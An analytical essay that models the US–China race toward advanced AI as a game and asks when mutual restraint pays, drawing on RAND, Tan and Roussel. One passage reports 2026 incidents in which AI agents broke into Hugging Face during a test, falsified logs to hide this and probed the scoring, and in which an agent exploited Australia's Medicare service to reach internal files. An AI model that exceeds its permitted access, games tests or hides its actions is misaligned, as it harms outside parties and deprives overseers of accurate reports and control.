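Racing may add to the risk from AI. If it doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also of little use to a developer that would lose too much by stopping when a system fails them.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think advocates of racing overstate the benefits of winning. A state may need to be many steps ahead of its rival to dominate it, and staying that far ahead is hard. They doubt that AI companies can stop a determined state from stealing their models, and a rival that is falling behind can also turn to sabotage. Military strength may depend on making large numbers of weapons, which better software alone does not produce. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, could open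 up a large lead, but it would also increase the chance that nobody controls the result. They call none of these points conclusive and lower their estimate of the benefits only modestly.

Doubts about the prize don't necessarily reduce the danger of war, because a rival acts on what it believes. If it wrongly believes that the racing state is about to gain a decisive advantage, it may attack, leaving that state with the worst combination, a war and no prize.

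Racing can also provoke a rival that would otherwise have held back, by convincing it that it must race to avoid domination. This can make racing a losing bet even in a prisoner's dilemma. With c at 10, a state gets 66 from racing alone and 60 from mutual restraint, but only 50 if its racing provokes its rival. Racing is then worse than mutual restraint if the chance of provoking the rival is above 37.5%. Rendall and colleagues count losing the race among their three main risks because a country that starts a race has no guarantee of winning it.

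The argument only works if the rival is not already racing. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought no race to AGI was under way, citing low government investment and the free movement of researchers. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. Over a year later, Rendall and colleagues still thought it far from clear that the United States and China were racing, though they think China may feel compelled to if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted.

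### Which dangers mutual restraint would remove

Some of the danger may remain even if both states hold back, and c should exclude that part. Katzke and Futerman expect that only well-resourced states could build the first ASI. But Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually make ASI possible on widely available hardware, and they cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If other developers would cause two-thirds of the danger anyway, a c of 40 falls to about 13. That is less than the gain of 16 from racing, so the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

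It also matters whether a second racing state adds to the danger the first has created. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) considers AI systems that improve themselves. In its examples, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the two sides' risks add up and a stag hunt when they do not, although the stag hunt example also assumes twice as much damage. With the RAND payoffs, if each racing state adds its own 40 to the loss, holding back saves 40 whatever the rival does, so a state with a racing gain of 16 holds back without any assurance. If each adds only 10, both race. A stag hunt can arise only if the second state to race adds less danger than the first.

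### The case for racing

The best-known case for racing is *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He expects states with superintelligence to completely dominate those without it, and he fears that a dictatorship could use it to make its rule permanent. He also addresses the danger of accidents, arguing that a country with a healthy lead can use part of it for safety, for example by doing extra alignment work during an intelligence explosion, while a country in a close race cannot. He adds that the leader could negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

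This is a serious challenge to the stag hunt model, which depends on racing being dangerous. If a cautious leader is safer than two close competitors, racing to get ahead might reduce the risk. Advocates also argue that safety researchers need frontier systems to study and could use them as assistants, so a slowdown would delay safety work too. In an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster AGI development could even make relations between the powers more stable.

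Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes China will refrain from a preventive attack and then either accept American terms or be defeated with tolerable losses. It also assumes that the US government wants a safety regime, but they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether ASI is aligned. They add that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home. These are good objections to the later stages of the plan but weaker ones to its first stage, since a government that expects its rival to race regardless may still prefer to have a lead.

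A government might also hope to race up to the dangerous step and stop there. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* separates building nuclear weapons from using them. If building lowers a state's payoff by 1 and a state that builds alone can take 2 from its rival, building is a prisoner's dilemma. Using the weapons is a stag hunt when each side can destroy the other. AI could have the same structure if most of the danger came from running the final system. A state would then want to build up to that point whatever its rival did. But the rival can't be sure where the state will stop, so the risk of a preventive attack would begin before that point.

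*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a prisoner's dilemma by a different route. It defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures how much the rivalry matters. Any state that pauses while its rival continues therefore becomes less secure. But the formula has no term for accidents, so it can't be used to show that accidents matter less than domination. Nor does the formula by itself guarantee a prisoner's dilemma. If both states gain one unit of capability, each one's security changes by 1 − ψ. When ψ is below 1, both states therefore prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, which makes this a game called deadlock.

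The paper's stronger point is that domination is an immediate risk, while misalignment lies in the future. Suppose the catastrophe would come ten years after the gain, and a government discounts future losses by 10% a year. It would then count a c of 40 as only about 15, just less than the racing gain of 16. A government with a short horizon could therefore face a prisoner's dilemma where a more patient one would face a stag hunt over the same danger. Discounting matters less if AI develops so fast that the gain and the catastrophe arrive together.

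Objections to a moratorium often concern the benefits it would postpone. *AI Ban Backers Risk Freezing Progress*, an October 2025 piece that Roussel and colleagues cite, raises this worry in its title. AI might speed up growth and help cure diseases, and people who die waiting do not benefit from a safer version later. We can add this to the test by letting L be what each state loses if both delay. Racing alone is then a losing bet only if c is greater than g + L. With c at 40 and g at 16, L would have to be more than 24 to bring back the prisoner's dilemma. L might be much smaller than that for a short slowdown, but it could be larger for a permanent ban.

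The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* says that Washington and Beijing are already in Tan's "suicide region" because each understands that the technology is unsafe but fears even more that the other will get it first. Fear of the rival can also keep a race going in a stag hunt, so this fear does not show that they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Whether the threat of sabotage helps

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state would not bid for sole control of superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. If the threat works, it greatly reduces T, the payoff from racing alone.

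The possibility of pre-emptive strikes worsens the rivalry in Root's models, whereas Katzke and Futerman treat it as a reason for restraint. The difference may lie in whether holding back protects a state from attack. If it does, the threat favours restraint, but otherwise the state may want to strike first or get ahead.

A RAND analyst argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat would not be credible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that better cyber defences could leave missile strikes as the only effective form of sabotage, with a risk of nuclear war. A calculation of c that assumes rivals can easily stop a project should not also include the full damage from a war that follows because they cannot.

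In Root's final model, accumulating risks such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems could make cooperation possible, but Root says the risks of AGI have not yet been quantified. So even a study that begins with mutual sabotage allows for restraint if the danger is large enough, though it doesn't establish that the danger is that large.

### Stag hunts without accident risk

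Some writers who call AI competition a stag hunt use the term differently. *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, a *Fortune* commentary by Babic and Wong (2026), describes the stag as both the gains from commercial AI development and the avoidance of harmful mistakes, such as an escalation that began because one side overestimated the threat from the other. The commentary is about trade and cooperation in general, not about slowing frontier development.

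These gains make racing less attractive only if racing would forfeit them. Babic and Wong discuss the American decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China for a 25% fee, which did not require either country to stop developing frontier AI. If trade is worth 10 to a state whether it races or holds back, it adds 10 to both T and R, so the difference between them, and the compensation needed for restraint, stays the same. Accident risk does reduce that difference because it lowers T, the value of the option that the state would give up.

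Trade can still help if racing would end it. In the prisoner's dilemma with c at 10, a state certain of its rival's restraint needs compensation of 6 to hold back, so trade worth more than 6 would be enough. But the trade is then a side payment, and the partner has to be willing to cut it off if the state races. If racing makes a mistaken war more likely, the expected loss from that added risk belongs in c. A hotline that would prevent such a war while both states kept racing is worth having, but it gives neither state a reason to slow down.

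### What a state must believe

A state will regard racing alone as worse than mutual restraint only if it holds the first five beliefs below. The sixth determines whether it can act on them without a payment. All six are in dispute.

| Belief | What is in dispute |
|---|---|
| Racing makes catastrophe more likely than careful development would. | Aschenbrenner thinks a healthy lead makes development safer. |
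| A catastrophe would harm the state even if it won the race. | Few deny this for a loss of control. Rendall and colleagues have doubts about preventive war, and the harm from concentrated power depends on who governs. |
| Restraint by both states would remove most of the danger. | Other developers may continue, and better algorithms may make ASI possible on ordinary hardware. |
| The expected loss exceeds the racing gain plus the cost of delay. | Nobody has agreed figures. Katzke and Futerman avoid the need for them by assuming that states want only to survive. |
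| A later catastrophe counts for enough beside an immediate gain. | *Some Simple Economics of AGI* treats domination as the immediate risk and misalignment as a future one. |
| The rival is likely enough to hold back. | Advocates of racing expect it to race regardless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that the state's own choice affects what the rival does. |

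## Deciding who bears the accident risk

A government may believe that racing risks a catastrophe that would ruin its own country, but this gives it no reason to hold back if its rival would cause the same catastrophe anyway. The danger reduces the compensation a state needs for restraint only to the extent that the state can escape the danger by holding back. Its restraint may let it escape all of the danger, some of it or none.

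The earlier formula, t = max(0, g − q·c), assumes that one racing state is enough to cause the whole loss and that both states suffer it. But some losses fall only on the state that races, and a shared loss may be larger when both states race than when one does.

### The general price of restraint

Let h be the expected loss that falls only on a state that races. Let c1 be the expected loss that each state suffers when one of them races, and c2 the expected loss that each suffers when both do. A state's expected accident loss is then h + c1 if it races alone, c1 if only the other state races, and h + c2 if both race.

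| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 0 | c1 |
| **State races** | h + c1 | h + c2 |

As before, these losses include only the danger that racing adds.

If the rival holds back, restraint spares the state h + c1. If the rival races, restraint spares it only h + c2 − c1, because it suffers c1 whatever it does. Racing brings the same gain, g, in both columns. For a state with confidence q in its rival's restraint, the price is therefore

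t = g − h − q·c1 − (1 − q)(c2 − c1),

or zero if the result is negative. With h at zero and c1 equal to c2, this is the earlier formula again.

Suppose g is 16 and each state expects to lose 20 if both race. The price still depends on how that loss arises.

| Who suffers the loss | h | c1 | c2 | Price | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the state that races | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Harmony |
| Both states, and one racer is enough to cause it | 0 | 20 | 20 | 16 − 20q, or 0 if q is above 0.8 | Stag hunt |
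| Both states, and each racer causes half | 0 | 10 | 20 | 6 | Prisoner's dilemma |

Because 20 is more than 16, restraint costs nothing if the loss is private. If one racer is enough to cause a shared loss, restraint costs nothing only once the state is at least 80% confident in its rival, and a state with no confidence would want 16. If each racer causes half the loss, the state wants 6 however confident it is. In that case, inspections will not make the deal any cheaper, though the payer may still want them to check that it is getting what it pays for.

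Moving from no confidence to full confidence that the rival will hold back changes the price, before the floor at zero, by c2 − 2·c1. Assurance therefore lowers the price only if the second racer adds less danger than the first, and raises it if the second adds more. The second could add more if the main danger were two automated military systems reacting to each other. With c1 at 2 and c2 at 20, the states are playing chicken. A state needs no compensation to hold back when it is sure its rival will race, but wants 14 when it is sure its rival will hold back.

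### Whether one racer is enough

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one, so only the winner's system can cause a disaster, and a second racer adds no danger. In a comment under the post, its author considers the case where the loser's system could cause one too. For a range of high risks, each side would then do better to pause, whatever the other did. In the general formula, this happens when c2 − c1, the danger that a second racer adds, is greater than g.

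Suppose instead that each racing state has its own chance, p, of causing the same catastrophe, and that the two chances are independent. The catastrophe can happen only once, so the second racer adds only 1 − p times as much danger as the first. If p is 10%, a c2 of 20 implies a c1 of about 10.5. The price is then about 6.5 at no confidence and 5.5 at full confidence, so assurance makes little difference. If p is 80%, c1 is about 16.7, and the price falls from about 12.7 at no confidence to zero at full confidence. For a given total loss, assurance lowers the price more when the disaster is likely than when it is unlikely but larger.

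However, the two chances are probably not independent. Rival laboratories use similar methods, so if one laboratory's control method fails, the other's may well fail too. The second racer then adds less danger than calculated, which makes assurance more useful.

The chance that a careful state prevents the disaster by winning the race has the opposite effect. A lone racer with a 70% chance of winning then causes only 70% of the danger that two racers would. If c2 is 20, c1 is 14 and the price is 10 − 8q, so a state must still be paid 2 even if it is certain the other will hold back.

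### Tan's suicide region

Tan derives the suicide region from a loss that both states share, as they do in the RAND model. The paper dates from December 2025, and Tan revised it in May 2026. Let V be the value of the AGI, I the cost of deploying it and D the damage that each state suffers if it goes wrong. The probability that it goes right is π, which rises with time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly. If the winner takes the whole prize, the expected payoffs are:

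- first state to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- other state: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from ruin, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. When a state compares deploying with letting its rival deploy, this term cancels out and leaves πV − I. However large D is, the state therefore prefers to go first once V is above I/π, which Tan calls the preemption threshold. Deployment is worth more than nothing to the state that deploys only if V is above the survival threshold, [I + (1 − π)D]/π. The suicide region lies between the two thresholds.

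For example, let I be 10, π 50% and D 100. The preemption threshold is 20 and the survival threshold is 120. If the AGI is worth 60, the state that deploys expects −30, but a state that lets its rival deploy expects −50. Doubling D raises the survival threshold to 220 and lowers these payoffs to −80 and −100. Deploying first is still better by 20. (Tan's formal statement subtracts the two thresholds in the wrong order, but the region does widen as D grows.)

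All this takes it as given that the rival will deploy if the state does not. Suppose instead that the state has confidence q that its rival won't deploy, and that it values a world in which neither deploys at zero, as Tan's survival threshold does. It then deploys only if

V > [I + q(1 − π)D]/π,

which is 20 + 100q in the example. With no confidence, this is Tan's preemption threshold, and with full confidence it is the survival threshold. If the AGI is worth 60, a state that is more than 40% confident in its rival waits.

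The RAND formula gives the same answer. The racing gain, g, is πV − I, or 20, and the shared loss, c, is (1 − π)D, or 50, so the price is 20 − 50q. The suicide region runs from g = 0 to g = c, so it is the range of values for which the two states are in a stag hunt. It widens as D grows because a bigger catastrophe turns prisoner's dilemmas into stag hunts. The states in Tan's model race throughout that range only because it sets their confidence at zero.

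Tan contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff, in which the state that waits survives, so a larger D does discourage a first strike. But Tan's threshold for a nuclear strike has the same form as the survival threshold for AGI when the winner takes everything. Waiting would be just as safe in the AGI race if the rival waited too.

Tan partly concedes this when discussing verification. If monitoring showed that a rival could not deploy for a long time, a state could ignore the preemption threshold and put safety first. Tan expects this restraint to end when one state gets close to deployment, because the other may rush out an unsafe system rather than lose. The practical disagreement is about whether confidence can last through the final stage of a race. If it can't, Tan's account describes that stage better, even if the RAND model describes the years before it.

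Firms also race at an expected loss in other models. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Once the market is large enough, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

### A state that thinks itself safer than its rival

The same payoffs determine the size of the "saviour premium", the extra reason a state has to deploy first if it thinks its own AGI is safer than its rival's. Suppose a state gives its own AGI a 50% chance of going right and its rival's a 45% chance. With D at 100, it expects to lose 50 if it deploys and 55 if its rival does. The premium is therefore 5, which lowers the state's preemption threshold from 20 to 10. If D is 200, the premium is 10 and the threshold falls to zero, so the state would deploy an AGI that was worth nothing to it, just to stop its rival from deploying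 one it considers more dangerous.

As evidence of this motive, Tan cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who have each justified building frontier AI partly by the danger of leaving it to others. At most one of them can be right that his company is the safest developer. A government could believe, with as little evidence, that it would develop AI more safely than a rival government.

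The premium counts only to the extent that the state expects its rival to race. With D at 100 and an AGI worth 60, the price of restraint is

20 − 50q + 5(1 − q) = 25 − 55q.

With no confidence in its rival, the state requires compensation of 25 rather than 20, but at about 45% confidence it requires none. Assurance is therefore worth slightly more to this state than to one that considers both AGIs equally dangerous, because it removes a worse alternative. The same calculation gives less reason to worry that warnings about AGI will backfire. With these probabilities, a larger D raises the required compensation only if the state is less than about 9% confident in its rival. Above that level, the state fears its own AGI more than its rival's.

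A state that holds this belief can also reduce the premium by helping to make its rival's AGI safer.

### When disaster strikes only the careless

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) makes the opposite assumption, that a disaster harms only the developer that ignored safety. Pairs of developers compete over many rounds for a large prize. In each round, a developer either follows safety precautions, at some cost, or skips them and works s times as fast. A developer that always skips them has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out all its earnings, while a careful rival keeps its own. The paper simulates 100 developers that tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

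In a short race, the prize matters far more than what a developer earns along the way. Han and colleagues measure earnings per round, so finishing sooner makes the prize worth more. A careless developer is s times as fast as a careful one but loses the prize to an accident with probability p. If the prize is worth 1 per round to a careful winner, two careful developers get 0.5 each. A careless developer racing a careful one gets s(1 − p), and the careful one gets roughly nothing. Two careless developers get s(1 − p)/2 each. If s is 1.5, which game the developers are playing depends on p.

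| Risk of disaster | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 80% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0 | Stag hunt |

Han and colleagues find two thresholds for the accident risk, p. Developers as a group do better by being careful if p is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33% here, but careful behaviour spreads through the population only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. Between these thresholds, they think regulation is necessary. The game becomes a stag hunt at a risk of 67%, so between 67% and 78% careless behaviour spreads even in a stag hunt. This happens because the upper threshold is the risk at which a developer would choose to be careful if it thought its rival equally likely to be careful or careless. With five developers, the upper threshold is 94%, because at least one is likely to be careless.

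A private risk of disaster makes a state hold back whatever its rival does only if the state has something to lose besides the prize. In the example with h at 20, restraint needed no compensation because a state could lose more by racing than it gained. This does not hold for a short race in Han and colleagues' model, where a disaster takes away only the winnings and a careful developer facing a careless one has almost nothing anyway.

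In a supplement, Han and colleagues model a disaster that also takes some or all of the careful developer's earnings. This changes little in a short race but more in a long one, where developers depend on what they earn in each round. One strategy in a long race is to begin carefully and then copy the rival's last move. With the costs and benefits that Han and colleagues use, and no chance of a careless developer being caught, developers who follow this strategy have the advantage over careless ones at any risk above 25% if only the careless developer loses its earnings. If the disaster takes everything from both, the risk must be above 50%, because a developer gains less by being careful when it suffers the loss anyway.

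*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) keeps the assumption that a disaster harms only the developer that causes it, but gives some developers many more connections than others. Careless development then becomes less common, and the paper suggests that regulators could influence everyone by concentrating on a few developers. This is more relevant to a government regulating its own companies than to a race between two states.

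Liability can shift part of a shared loss onto whoever deploys AGI. Tan proposes that anyone who wants to deploy it should first post collateral and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. They would lose it whether or not a disaster follows, since nobody could collect after a global catastrophe. Tan's equations use a simpler rule, in which the state that deploys pays only if the AGI goes wrong. With the earlier numbers, a liability of 100 would raise the preemption threshold from 20 to 120, the same as the survival threshold, so no state would deploy at an expected loss to itself. Tan recommends 200, or 2D, because the other state suffers D too.

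No state or company could post collateral equal to the cost of global ruin, as Tan accepts, though smaller sums would still discourage some deployments. For two rival states, the bigger problem is that Tan's scheme needs an authority able to take the money, and no authority has that power over the United States and China. Tan's other remedy, sharing the prize, instead reduces what each side gains by racing.

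### Where the harm lands

To use the general formula, an analyst has to sort real dangers by who would suffer from them. Failures inside the developer belong mostly in h. An AI system might destroy its developer's data or sabotage its next training run, and the developer would avoid these losses by being careful, whatever its rivals did. But a company's loss is not always an equal loss to its government, and h should include only what the government minds losing.

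Cross-border cyber incidents are harder to classify. If an American company's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) damage another American company, the loss is private from Washington's point of view, though the developer may pay little of it. If they damage a hospital in China, the loss is China's, and it gives the United States a reason to hold back only if China retaliates or claims compensation, or if Washington cares about the victims. Abraham and colleagues note that one country may be better than another at pushing risks onto others. With g at 16, a state that bears all of a private loss of 20 holds back without compensation, but if half of that loss falls abroad, it needs 6 in compensation.

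A global loss of control belongs in c1 and c2, because both states suffer no matter who causes it. A cyber incident could also become a shared loss. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, cited by Voice of America, raises the case of an incident affecting nuclear command and control. If that led to war, the harm would spread beyond the country where the incident began.

The incidents of 2026 were mostly cyber incidents and mainly harmed outsiders. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report that VOA cites. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. METR found that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly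 at learning how the test was scored. The direct victim was another American company, so for the United States the damage belongs in h.

A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had been looking for public figures on government spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, Australia. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* reports that when the agent did not get the figures by the normal route, it exploited a weakness in Australia's Medicare statistics service and reached internal files, but no individual patient records. OpenAI did not notify the agency that runs the service until 10 September. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed before a parliamentary inquiry that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not reported it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* adds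 that OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and that the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

The Medicare breach harmed Australia, which is not one of the two states in the models of the race. It reduces the compensation the United States would need to hold back only through its effect on relations with an ally or through legal claims. OpenAI bears some of the cost of such incidents. It was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing data for signs of misbehaviour by its models, or over $180 million if the review lasted a year. For the American government, that sum is negligible compared with the possible value of AGI.

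Anthropic has had similar incidents. In July, the Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had disclosed that its models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests, and that a malicious software package from one of them ran on 15 systems. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it knew of no cases involving Australian government websites. The two companies' incidents were separate, so restraint by one would not have prevented the other's. This kind of harm probably grows with each additional racer, so assurance does little to change its effect on the price.

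These incidents are a poor basis for estimating the cost of a catastrophe. They show that agents sometimes go beyond what their developers intended, but not how often a breach would grow into something nobody could stop. The developers could investigate afterwards, which they could not do after a permanent loss of control. The incidents also don't show how much of the danger comes from racing, because nobody knows how many breaches careful development would have produced. The delay in discovering the Medicare breach is more informative. The agency running the service had not noticed the breach by September, so a government should not assume that it would notice the early stages of something worse.

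Tan doubts that even a much larger accident would slow the race, because a higher estimate of D lowers both states' payoffs equally. Again, this argument holds only for a state with no confidence in its rival. Suppose an accident persuaded a state that the shared loss was 30 rather than 20, and one racer was still enough to cause it. If the state had no confidence in its rival, its price would stay at 16, but at 50% confidence its price would fall from 6 to 1.

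Most governments would face several of these dangers at once. The invented figures below show how to combine them, assuming a total loss of 20 if both states race. Each column gives one state's expected losses.

| Danger | It races alone | Its rival races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures inside the developer | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Cyber incidents | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Global loss of control | 12 | 12 | 16 |
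| Total | 15 | 13 | 20 |

Restraint saves this state 15 if its rival holds back, but only 7 (20 less 13) if its rival races. With g at 16, the price is

16 − 15q − 7(1 − q) = 9 − 8q.

The state wants 9 if it is sure that its rival will race and 1 if it is sure that its rival will hold back. The 16 is probably the hardest figure to estimate, since it depends on how much danger a second racer would add to a loss of control. If the second racer added none, that figure would be 12, and a state sure that its rival will race would want 13 instead of 9. A state sure that its rival will hold back would still want 1, because it does not need to know what would happen if both raced.

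## Allowing for a leader and a follower

A state that is already ahead in AI may have little to gain by racing, while a state that is behind may have no other way to win. The leader may then prefer to pause and the follower to race, whatever the other does. Calling the game a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt would misdescribe the preferences of at least one of them. An offer based on either label could mean paying a leader that needs no payment, or reassuring a follower that would race anyway.

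### How a gap changes the risks that rivals take

Formal models of this problem began with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), published in *AI & Society* in 2016. In their model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety is s, its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

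Suppose there are two teams, and the leader is ahead by Δ and has safety level s. To overtake, the follower must cut its own safety to s − Δ, and winning is then worth s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), so the follower stays back if s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore Δ/e, or 1 if that is lower. At that maximum, a leader with a lead of 0.3 runs a 70% risk of disaster if enmity is 1, and a 40% risk if enmity is 0.5.

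The follower never wins in this example, but its temptation to cut corners determines how careful the leader can be. Paying the follower could therefore make the leader safer. If the follower received t for staying back, the leader could raise its safety level to (Δ + t)/e. With a lead Δ of 0.3 and an enmity e of 0.5, a payment of 0.2 would raise the leader's safety from 0.6 to 1, which is worth 0.4 to the leader, twice the payment.

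In this example, a close race is the most dangerous kind because a small lead leaves little room for safety. But Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a close race can also be safer. In their model, a follower that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. A very hostile follower that is not far behind will gamble on an unsafe version. If that follower catches up, the shared risk falls because it can compete with a technology it understands better and no longer needs to gamble.

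A laboratory experiment gives this some support. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people's choices depended on what their opponent had done and on whether they were ahead or behind. Their general attitude to risk did not significantly predict how often they chose the unsafe option once the analysis controlled for these factors. These analyses were exploratory, and how people play a game is weak evidence of how governments behave.

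### A model with a gap

Roussel and colleagues built their May 2026 model of a moratorium on artificial superintelligence (ASI) around the difference between a leader and a follower, which they call the frontrunner and the laggard. The model has four main variables.

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in such things as computing power, research progress and GDP. It is 0 if the states are equal.
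- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where coming second costs nothing, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled ASI, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be for each state if a safe win is worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how often the state that is behind wins anyway.

A state that wins safely gets 1, a state that loses safely gets 1 − W, and both get −C in a catastrophe. A state that pauses and wins never causes a catastrophe. A state that races and wins causes one 15% of the time, so its safety level is 0.85. In return, racing moves it forward by 0.15 on the scale that measures the gap. If both states choose the same policy, the leader's chance of winning is

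1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and no longer enmity.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team with the highest enmity considers a disaster no worse than losing to a rival. Roussel and colleagues let a disaster be worse than losing even when the winner takes everything, and they replace the sliding scale of safety with a choice between racing and pausing. These two changes produce a stag hunt and a case in which only the follower races, neither of which they found in the earlier model.

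If the rival pauses, racing is the better choice when

W × (increase in chance of winning) > 0.15 × (chance of winning by racing) × (1 + C).

This has the same form as the RAND test. The left side is the gain from racing and the right side is the expected loss. The loss contains 1 + C because a state that wins and then loses control forfeits the safe win and also suffers the catastrophe. Both the gain and the expected loss depend on who is ahead, so the result can differ between the two states.

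### The four thresholds

Each state has two thresholds for C. Above its cooperation threshold, it pauses if its rival pauses. Above its unilateral break threshold, it pauses even if its rival races. Let m be the chance that its rival wins when both choose the same policy, and let B be 0.15/σ. The thresholds are then

- cooperation: W(1 − e^(−B))m/0.15 − 1
- unilateral break: 0.85W(e^B − 1)m/0.15 − 1

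If the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1, these come to about 5.18m − 1 and 19.73m − 1. When the states are equal, m is 50% for both. When they differ by 0.2, m is 12% for the leader and 88% for the follower.

| Threshold | What the state does above it | No gap | Gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's cooperation | Pauses if the follower pauses | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| Leader's unilateral break | Pauses even if the follower races | 8.9 | 1.4 |
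| Follower's cooperation | Pauses if the leader pauses | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Follower's unilateral break | Pauses even if the leader races | 8.9 | 16.4 |

A gap between the leader and the follower lowers both of the leader's thresholds and raises both of the follower's. The leader is likely to win anyway, so racing adds little to its chances and puts a probable safe win at risk, while the follower has less to lose.

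Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four "worlds" by which outcomes are stable (Nash equilibria). In Preemption, the only stable outcome is for both to race. In Trust, both racing and both pausing are stable. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races. In Safe Harmony, both pause.

Equal states are in Preemption if C is below about 1.6, in Trust if it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and in Safe Harmony if it is higher. In Trust, each state will pause only if it is confident enough that the other will too. The confidence it needs falls from about 79% when C is 2 to about 20% when C is 5.

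With a gap of 0.2 and C still at 2, the states are in Subversion. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower pauses | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| **Leader races** | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

Whether the follower races or pauses, the leader does better by pausing, so for the leader this is a game of harmony. The follower does better by racing whether the leader races or pauses, and it ranks the four outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma. If the leader pauses, racing raises the follower's chance of winning from 12% to 38% but brings a 6% risk of catastrophe. The follower's payoff rises from 0.12 to 0.21, so it would need compensation worth about 0.09 of a safe win to pause.

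With these values, Subversion can occur only if the gap is more than about 0.13, which is close to the 0.15 that a state gains by racing. If the gap is smaller, the follower would become the favourite, or nearly so, if it alone raced, so a leader that wanted to pause could not safely ignore the follower.

### Whom to pay and whom to assure

How the two states would respond to an offer depends on C, even if the gap stays at 0.2.

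| C | Leader | Follower | Result with no offer | What would get both to pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.4 | Does what it expects the follower to do | Races | Both race | Payment for the follower, assurance for the leader |
| 1.4 to 3.6 | Pauses | Races | Only the follower races | Payment for the follower |
| 3.6 to 16.4 | Pauses | Does what it expects the leader to do | Both pause | Assurance for the follower, if it doubts the leader |
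| Above 16.4 | Pauses | Pauses | Both pause | Nothing |

In the first row, both states race, but only the follower has a prisoner's dilemma ranking. This is why Roussel and colleagues say that Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma but is not identical to it. The leader prefers to pause if the follower does, so it needs no payment once it can see that the follower has accepted one and is pausing.

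In the second row, assurance that the leader will pause slightly raises the follower's price. If the follower expects the leader to race, its price is about 0.06, because racing adds only 9 percentage points to its chance of winning. If it is sure that the leader will pause, racing adds 26 points and the price is 0.09.

The leader has good reason to pay the follower not to race. When the follower races, the leader's payoff falls from 0.88 to 0.51, a loss of 0.37. About 0.26 of this loss comes from a lower chance of winning and 0.11 from the risk of catastrophe. Any payment between 0.09 and 0.37 would therefore leave both states better off, if a safe win is worth about the same to each. If it is worth much more to the follower, compensating the follower for 0.09 of its win could cost more than the leader is willing to pay.

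The follower's price is sensitive to the winner's advantage and to uncertainty. If W is 0.7 instead of 1, the price falls from 0.09 to about 0.01. If W stays at 1 but σ doubles to 0.2, the follower no longer needs any payment, provided that it trusts the leader to pause. Greater uncertainty gives the follower a better chance of winning without racing, so racing improves that chance by less.

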